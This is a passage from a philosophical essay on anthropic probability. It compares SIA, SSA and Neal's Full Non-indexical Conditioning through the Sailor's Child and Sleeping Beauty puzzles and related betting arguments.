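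Armstrong concluded in 2018 that anthropic probability was not a coherent concept and that one should ask only what to do. He changed his mind in *Anthropic probabilities* (2019), where he treated SIA, SSA and FNC as correct answers to different questions. If the experiment with the two universes ran many times, SIA would give the proportion of your copies who live in large universes. SSA would give the proportion of large universes among those containing a version of you, and FNC would give the proportion among those containing an exact copy of you. FNC's answer changes over time because fewer people count as exact copies of you as you see more. He kept this view in *Anthropics: different probabilities, different questions* (2021).

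In effect, FNC is SSA with a reference class of people who have exactly your memories. This class shrinks whenever you notice something new, and SSA gives different answers for different classes. So Neal does not completely escape the dependence on a reference class that he criticises in SSA, although FNC leaves no choice about which class to use.

### "I see it" and "someone sees it"

Barlow's analysis of two other papers explains where the foreseeable changes come from, though he does not discuss Neal or FNC. If I see a red wall, then someone sees a red wall, but the second fact is weaker than the first. If I know the first and condition only on the second, I discard evidence. Barlow calls the weaker fact an "improper conditioning event". He proves that, with his thirder probabilities, conditioning on it gives the right answer if no two observers can see the same thing.

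When several observers can see the same thing, Barlow weights each hypothesis by the expected number of observers who see it, as SIA does. The expected number of awakenings on which the AI Beauty's first bit is 0 is 1/2 on Heads and 1 on Tails. After seeing a 0, she therefore gives Heads a probability of 1/3, the same as before, so she has no change in her probability to foresee.

Cisewski and colleagues, in a 2016 paper on Sleeping Beauty, conditioned on the fact that some awakening has the feature Beauty observes. Barlow says this is why they could get a range of probabilities for Heads by varying the feature. He finds the same mistake in a 2007 paper by the physicists Hartle and Srednicki, who imagined a universe that goes through a series of cycles. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, each almost certain to contain observers. On one theory every cycle is red, and on the other only one is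 red and the rest are blue. The theories start out equally likely, and we see that our cycle is red.

Hartle and Srednicki asked how likely observers were to see red in at least one cycle. This is almost certain on both theories, so the theory with a single red cycle keeps a probability of about 1/2. Barlow reduces that probability to 1/1001, because the other theory predicts 1,000 times as many observers who see red. He shows that their formula cannot give the probability that we see red, because the probabilities for red and blue can add up to more than 1, and we cannot see both. Van Horn's total of 5/4 arises in the same way. Van Horn uses it to excuse the change in Beauty's credence, but on Barlow's analysis it is a sign that she has conditioned on the wrong fact.

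Conditioning on all your memories, as Neal insists, would prevent the error in the cosmological example. Each red cycle has only a minute chance of producing someone with everything you remember, so such a person is about 1,000 times as likely to exist if there are 1,000 red cycles as if there is one. FNC then also gives 1/1001. In ordinary cases, therefore, Barlow's criticism affects the justification for FNC much more than its answers.

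Van Horn prefers the weaker fact because, he argues, "today is Monday" is not a legitimate proposition in probability theory. It is true at some times in the experiment and false at others, whereas "Beauty sees a 0 on some day" is either true or false for the whole experiment. A commenter replied that if the researchers give Beauty a cookie on Monday and ice cream on Tuesday, she can surely have a belief about whether she will get a cookie in five minutes.

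Barlow answers the technical worry by treating each combination of a coin result and a location as a separate possibility, so that the usual axioms of probability apply. The coin alone does not determine the probabilities of these combinations, so he needs further principles, such as agreement between inside and outside observers. FNC needs only the probabilities of facts about the world, which is an advantage if you doubt those principles.

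### Very large universes

Human beings are not short of experiences in the way the AI Beauty is, but in a large enough universe someone else would have all of yours. Neal estimates how large it would have to be. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and if each one stores a single bit of useful information, the number of possible sets of memories is

$$2^{10^{11}} \approx 10^{3 \times 10^{10}}$$

This number has about 30 billion digits. The number of distinguishable human genomes, which by his estimate has about 180,000 digits, is negligible in comparison. He then supposes that all 10²² stars in the observable universe have inhabited planets, each with 10¹⁰ observers in each of 10¹⁰ generations, which makes 10⁴² observers. Dividing the first number by 10⁴² gives how many times larger the universe would have to be for you to have a likely duplicate, and this removes only 42 of the 30 billion digits.

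FNC deals with the Freak Observers puzzle in any universe much too small to be expected to contain duplicates of you. Somebody somewhere has probably made a faulty measurement with the same result as one you remember, but that person is very unlikely to have all your other memories. Someone with all your memories is much more likely to exist if the measurement was correct, so you can trust it. In a universe full of duplicates, such a person would exist whether or not the measurement was correct, so their existence would not be evidence that it was.

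A commenter on Armstrong's 2018 post argues that rules like FNC lead to an even worse result, because these rules favour simple theories on which your memories are certain to occur somewhere. The simplest may be that the universe is infinite random noise that occasionally forms a brain.

When discussing the puzzles, Neal initially excludes universes so large that everything happens somewhere. He warns that they would also upset ordinary ideas about decisions and ethics, since it is unclear why anyone should strive for a good outcome here if every outcome happens somewhere anyway. This is a reasonable warning about thought experiments, but Barlow notes that many cosmological models involve infinite universes. FNC cannot simply be applied to these models as it is to the Sailor's Child problem.

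### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Even without duplicates, FNC favours theories with more observers. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other predicts ten. Under SIA, the first becomes a trillion times as probable as the second, and almost no experiment could reverse that conclusion, because a contrary result would more likely come from a faulty experiment. FNC gives about the same odds, since each extra species is another chance for someone with your memories to exist. Neal thinks whether this preference is justified may depend on whether the theories differ in the density of observers or in the size of the universe.

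His example of a difference in density is Marochnik's 1983 theory that Earth-like planets form only in a part of the galaxy where stars orbit nearly in step with the spiral arms. Suppose this is a tenth of the galaxy, and that under the rival theory such planets can form anywhere. If you do not know where the Sun is, FNC and SIA give odds of 10:1 against Marochnik. If you then find that the Sun is in the special region, the odds return to 1:1. The sailor's child likewise raises his probability of being an only child from 1/3 to 1/2 after finding his city first in the *Guide*. SSA, with all intelligent observers as the reference class, gives odds of 1:1 before you locate the Sun and 10:1 in favour of Marochnik afterwards.

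To check these answers, Neal invents companions who live in the atmosphere of every star, including stars without planets. Those in our Sun discover that it has an inhabited planet. This was ten times as probable under the rival theory, so they also give odds of 10:1 against Marochnik's theory, and they return to 1:1 when they learn where the Sun is. Neal compares them to someone testing whether a certain fish lives only in acidic lakes. Finding the fish in an acidic lake doesn't help, because both theories allow it to live there.

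As with the mother and child, SSA can restore agreement by putting both kinds of observer in the reference class. But if the star-beings are few, they must favour Marochnik's theory before observing anything else, only because it makes it less surprising that they are not planet-dwellers. If they are very numerous, this effect disappears but the humans' answers change, even though the number of star-beings seems to have nothing to do with planets.

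Applying FNC here requires care, because your memories may include pictures of the night sky that nobody on a distant planet could have seen. Neal compares this to guessing from photographs whether a house is in India or Canada. An expert could tell, but someone who cannot must treat both as possible. Similarly, if you cannot use what you know of the Earth to work out where it lies in the galaxy, you must allow that any Earth-like planet in the galaxy might have produced you. The probabilities in FNC can therefore reflect ignorance as well as chance.

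FNC is also less presumptuous than SIA may at first seem. There are about 10²¹ times as many bacteria as humans, so SIA seems to greatly raise the probability that bacteria are intelligent. Neal points out that SSA then cancels this increase, since if bacteria were intelligent, you would almost certainly have been one. FNC doesn't raise the probability in the first place, because intelligent bacteria would not make a human with your memories any more likely to exist. The Doomsday Argument fails under FNC for a similar reason, because someone with your memories, including your place in the birth order, is equally likely to exist however many people are born after you.

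Theories that differ in the size of the universe are harder for FNC to handle. FNC favours the larger universe roughly in proportion to its size, until duplicates become likely and the preference levels off. The companions no longer provide an independent check, because a larger universe would also contain more star-beings. None of them would be like the child's mother, who was going to exist whichever way the coin landed.

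Neal holds that this version supports no clear conclusions and so gives no reason to reject FNC. But under FNC, someone who finds the two theories equally plausible and then conditions on all his memories must favour the larger universe by a trillion to one if it has a trillion times as many observers. To avoid this, he would have to give larger universes a lower probability from the start, or use FNC only to compare universes of the same size.

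## Does the Sailor's Child settle the Sleeping Beauty problem?

In a May 2018 comment on Van Horn's *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, Neal wrote that he had thought the Sailor's Child "should put the whole issue to rest", but that people who make philosophical arguments usually expect this and seldom end the debate. His argument requires both that the child should give Heads a probability of 1/3 and that Beauty's position is like the child's in every way that matters. Chris Leong disputed the answer of 1/3 for the child on LessWrong. Van Horn, who had been a halfer until he read Neal's paper, thought the two cases differed in some details.

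### Who is "I"?

Leong made his objection in June 2018, in a long exchange with Neal. Standard probability theory deals with claims whose truth doesn't depend on who makes them, but "I am an only child" is true for some speakers and false for others. Leong therefore thought the child had to replace "I" with something else before calculating anything, and could do so in more than one way.

Neal replied that probability theory would then be useless for almost every real problem. Suppose a doctor tells a cancer patient that chemotherapy would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 90%. It would be absurd for the patient to refuse it because "I will survive" contains the word "I". Leong answered that the patient can replace "I" with his name and ask whether Radford Neal will survive. Neal said that the sailor's child can do the same, but Leong pointed out that the coin affects which children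 exist, so it matters how a child comes to have the name.

Leong called the two women Amy and Barbara. Suppose Amy has decided to call any child she has by the sailor Radford. A Radford then has a 1/2 chance of existing on Heads and is certain to exist on Tails, so Heads has probability 1/3. Suppose instead that one of the sailor's children is always called Radford. An only child gets the name, and if there are two children, someone picks one at random. A Radford then exists whichever way the coin lands, so Heads stays at 1/2.

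Both calculations are correct, but under the random scheme a child learns something about the coin from his name. On Tails one child does not receive the name, and he can infer that he has a sibling. Once Amy knows that she has a child, her credence in Heads is 1/3. If her child then receives the name, her credence rises to 1/2, because he was certain to receive it on Heads and had a probability of 1/2 of receiving it on Tails. If he does not receive it, her credence falls to 0. The child in Neal's story knows of no such scheme, so he has no evidence that would move him from 1/3 to 1/2.

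A halfer can reply that the name was only meant to stand for "whoever is asking", and that the child should treat himself as randomly drawn from the sailor's children. This is SSA with a narrow reference class. It gives 1/2, but the child then disagrees with his mother. Leong's objection therefore shows how someone could consistently reject 1/3, but it gives little reason to do so.

Neal's own reply was more practical. Suppose the child is considering an expensive search for a half-sibling and asks you how likely it is that one exists. Neal thought you should simply tell him 2/3, without first asking how his mother chose his name. Leong was not persuaded. He had said earlier that the answer depends on whether you account for the extra child in the probability or in the decision, and he ended the exchange by saying that they were stuck.

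Formal notation does not settle whether to condition on the sailor having a child in port A either. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, write the puzzle as a short program. It tosses the coin, picks the order of the *Guide*, lists the ports where the sailor has a child, and keeps only the outcomes in which port A is on the list. The program gives 1/3, or 1/2 if the last step is removed.

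But a halfer could replace that line with one that picks one of the sailor's children at random and keeps only the outcomes in which that child lives in port A. Heads and Tails then each have a weight of 1/4, so the answer is 1/2 again. The notation makes each side's assumption easy to see, but the two sides can still disagree about which assumption fits the child.

### The child who might never have been born

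Di Lavore and colleagues call the Sailor's Child an equivalent formulation of Sleeping Beauty but do not argue for the equivalence. One obvious difference is that the child might never have been born, whereas Beauty was certain to wake. A halfer can therefore accept that the child's existence is evidence for Tails and still agree with Lewis that Beauty has no new evidence when she wakes.

Neal's picture of the awakenings as children of Sunday's Beauty suggests an answer, because the difference disappears if the child is compared with a single awakening. The sailor was certain to have at least one child, just as Beauty was certain to wake at least once. It was uncertain whether this particular woman would have a child, just as it was uncertain whether Beauty would be awake today, since today may be Tuesday.

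Halfers will object that Beauty is not a new person each morning and that she remembers her Sunday credence of 1/2. But if Neal is right that the puzzle is not about updating, her credence on waking should be the same as if she had no memory of Sunday and had learned the rules of the experiment from a card beside the bed.

In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz argues that the answer to Sleeping Beauty depends on whether there are genuinely diachronic norms, rules that tie what you should believe now to what you believed before. He thinks that 1/2 is the most plausible answer if such norms exist, and that 1/3 follows if they don't. The sailor's child, unlike Beauty, has no earlier credence for such a rule to preserve. So a halfer who believes in these norms can consistently answer 1/3 for the child and 1/2 for Beauty.

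In *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, Schwarz treats Beauty's situation as epistemic fission, in which one state of belief has more than one successor. This is close to Neal's picture, but Schwarz thinks it brings out a tension between following your present evidence and holding on to your earlier beliefs. Describing the awakenings as children, as Neal can, does not by itself show that they inherit nothing that matters. Ackermans argues that Schwarz's defence of Lewis fails even after some improvement, so this defence of the halfer position is also disputed.

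Schwarz's post also discusses a question Kenny Easwaran asked him after a talk, about how confident in Heads Beauty should be on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. The intuitive answer is 1/2, so a thirder has to explain why her credence falls after Sunday and then recovers. Under FNC, it recovers because the researchers wake Beauty exactly once on Wednesday whichever way the coin landed, so her experiences then are equally probable on Heads and Tails.

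### From the child to Beauty in small steps

Van Horn told Neal that it took him some time to see how the two problems were related. He concluded that the Sailor's Child matches a modified Sleeping Beauty problem in which Beauty's two awakenings are certain to differ and, on Heads, a second coin toss determines whether the researchers wake her on Monday or Tuesday.

His example of the white and black marbles makes both changes at once. The colours correspond to the two cities, and their random order corresponds to both the *Guide* and the second coin. Beauty has a 1/2 chance of ever waking beside a white marble if the coin lands Heads, and is certain to do so once if it lands Tails. If she sees a white marble on waking and conditions on the fact that she wakes beside one at some point, her credence in Heads falls to 1/3, with the same numbers as in Amy's case.

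This case is awkward for a halfer who accepted 1/3 for the child on the grounds that the child might never have been born. Beauty was certain to wake, but not to wake beside a white marble. She also had a credence on Sunday, which she now updates in the ordinary way. To stay at 1/2, she must take her evidence to be "the marble I see today is white" and treat today as a random draw from the days on which she is awake, as Leong does. Seeing white is then no evidence about the coin.

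The child could also make that reply, by treating himself as a random draw from the sailor's children. A halfer who stops at the marbles therefore needs a reason to treat one person's awakenings as a random draw but not two people's births. The continuity of Beauty's life might provide one, although it is not obvious how.

The next step is to take the marbles away and leave Beauty with ordinary experiences, which will almost certainly differ between the days without anyone arranging it. Dorr, in *A challenge for halfers*, examines this step with a skylight. On each day the weather can be in any of n equally probable states, independently of the other day and of the coin. If Beauty conditions on the fact that she wakes at least once in the weather she now sees, then

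$$P(\text{Heads}) = \frac{n}{3n-1}$$

This is Van Horn's formula with q equal to 1/n. With seven kinds of weather, it gives 0.35.

Dorr was replying to Roger White, who had imagined a Beauty for whom each scheduled waking has only a chance c of succeeding. If she conditions on waking at least once, her credence in Heads is 1/(3 − c), which is 1/2 if she is certain to wake and close to 1/3 if she is very unlikely to wake on any given day. White presented this as a challenge to thirders, whose answer stays at 1/3 whatever the value of c. But a halfer who reasons in White's way moves gradually from 1/2 towards the child's answer as waking becomes less certain, so there is no sharp boundary between someone who was bound to wake and someone who was not.

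Dorr argues that the same reasoning commits the halfer to a credence in heads of almost 1/3 in any realistic version of the original problem. Beauty was not certain to wake with these shadows on the ceiling, this traffic noise and this degree of hunger, even if she was certain to wake. A halfer can still keep 1/2 if Beauty knows that her awakenings will be exactly alike, and Dorr notes that Christopher Meacham had recently endorsed this view.

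Dorr objects to it by imagining a Beauty who wakes in complete sensory deprivation and knows that she will soon be allowed to open her eyes. Her credence in heads starts at 1/2, although she knows that whatever weather she sees will lower it towards 1/3. He finds this absurdly irrational.

FNC has the same consequence, as the example of the AI Beauty who sees random bits showed. Dorr is a thirder, but he thinks the weather obviously can't matter in this way. In his view, some of Beauty's evidence is irreducibly about her own position, so a list of what happens in the experiment can't capture all of it. He therefore answers 1/3 however many kinds of weather there are, except in unusual cases, such as a universe where Beauty is the only rational being.

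Under FNC, the answer for the sailor's child also applies to a human Beauty, with a difference too small to notice. It stops applying only when Beauty's awakenings are identical, which is also where Meacham's halfer rejects the comparison. Someone who finds the change in the answer at that point unacceptable can follow Dorr to 1/3, but must then give up Neal's explanation of why 1/3 is right.

### What is an only-child ticket worth?

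Neal thinks betting can persuade people even if it proves nothing to someone with a different theory of decision. Suppose that each of the sailor's children can buy a ticket that pays 1 dollar if its holder is an only child. At a price of x dollars, the child gains 1 − x on Heads. On Tails there are two children and each loses x. The break-even price depends on how you combine their results:

| Treatment of the children's gains | Expected gain | Break-even price |
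|---|---|---|
| Add them up | ½(1 − x) − ½(2x) | 1/3 |
| Average them within each family | ½(1 − x) − ½x | 1/2 |

A sailor who knows the coin is fair can therefore recommend either price to his future children without needing a view about what they should believe.

Leong used a similar point to explain how a halfer can bet like a thirder. Imagine a coupon that pays 1 dollar on Heads, sold by a faulty system that charges you twice on Tails. If the probability of Heads is p and the listed price is c, you expect to pay c(p + 2(1 − p)) for something worth p. The fair price is then

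$$c = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

With p = 1/2, this is 1/3. According to Leong, Beauty can keep a credence of 1/2 and account for the second bet in the price.

Neal replied that Beauty makes two separate decisions, each with its own payoff, and that she need not combine them. This is debatable in Beauty's case, since the same woman pays twice. The sailor's children are a better example for Neal because each child pays only once. A child who cares only about his own money and has a credence of 1/2 should be willing to pay 50 cents for the bet, but his mother would tell him to pay no more than a third of a dollar.

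She could have chosen that price before the toss, thinking only of the one child she might have. There was a 1/4 chance that the coin would land Heads and she would have a child, who would gain 1 − x. There was a 1/2 chance of Tails, and then her child would lose x. The expected gain and loss are equal when x is 1/3. The usual objection to Beauty's bets, that they count Tails twice, does not apply to this plan.

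Neal also gave an example in which only one of Beauty's bets can count. Beauty may send her brother a message advising him how to bet on the coin. He receives it after Tuesday, and if she sends two messages, he gets only the later one. He can take a bet that wins 90 dollars on Tails and loses 100 on Heads, or one that wins 90 on Heads and loses 100 on Tails. Since the coin is fair, he should take neither.

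A thirder gives equal probability to Heads on Monday, Tails on Monday and Tails on Tuesday. She ignores Tails on Monday, because a later message would replace hers in that case. Heads and Tails are equally probable in the remaining cases, so she advises against both bets. A Lewisian halfer gives the three cases probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If she also ignores Tails on Monday, Heads seems twice as probable as Tails, and she wrongly recommends the bet on Heads.

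The halfer can avoid this mistake by assuming that she will write the same message on both days. Recommending Heads then costs her brother 100 dollars in both Tails cases, and the expected result is 90/2 − 100/4 − 100/4 = −5 dollars, which is correct. But a thirder who makes the same assumption wrongly expects a recommendation of Tails to bring in 90 × 2/3 − 100 × 1/3, or about 27 dollars.

The example therefore tests a credence and a decision theory together. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this point to defend the halfer position. It cites Rachael Briggs, who extended an idea of Frank Arntzenius and found that a halfer is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the halfer would accept but that guarantees a loss, only if the halfer also follows causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist in Beauty's position treats the choice on the other day as independent of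 the present one, while an evidential decision theorist expects to choose the same way both times. The paper argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for Sleeping Beauty. The thirder can say the same about evidential decision theory, but the dispute is then about decision theory rather than Beauty's credence.

Van Horn had called betting arguments a red herring, but he returned to them in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, where he argued that the effective payoffs in the usual halfer and thirder arguments are both wrong. For example, an AI Beauty who has seen one random bit has credence 2/5 in Heads and 3/5 in Tails. On Tails, there is a 1/3 chance that she sees the same bit at her other awakening, in which case her choice settles two bets, so it settles 4/3 bets on average. Since 3/5 × 4/3 = 4/5, which is twice 2/5, she should pay 1/3 of a dollar for a ticket that pays $1 on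 Heads. The right price is also 1/3 if she has seen no bits and her credence in Heads is 1/2, or if she has seen very many and it is practically 1/3, so her credence can't be inferred from the price she should pay.

In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) rejects the assumption that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets, and gives her a strategy that is optimal in the long run. With that strategy, a thirder is safe from Dutch books spread over time, but a halfer is not. This helps the thirder in Beauty's case, where one bettor's wealth carries over from one bet to the next. The result does not obviously extend to the Sailor's Child problem, where two half-siblings who have never met would each bet with their own money.

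Armstrong lists the Sailor's Child among the variants of Sleeping Beauty. His anthropic decision theory avoids the disputed credences by addressing what people in such problems should do rather than what they should believe. Each person uses the coin's ordinary probability, 1/2, and chooses as if deciding for everyone whose decision is linked to his own. Children who care about the family's total gain will pay 1/3 for the ticket, and those who care about its average gain will pay 1/2.

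The same goes for the search that Neal described. Suppose searching costs each child s and is worth b to him if he has a sibling. Children who add up the family's results should search if s is less than 2b/3, just as they would if they accepted Neal's probability of 2/3. Children who average the results should search only if s is less than b/2. A child who cares only about his own money and his own chance of finding a sibling does neither, and he still needs to know how likely he is to have one.
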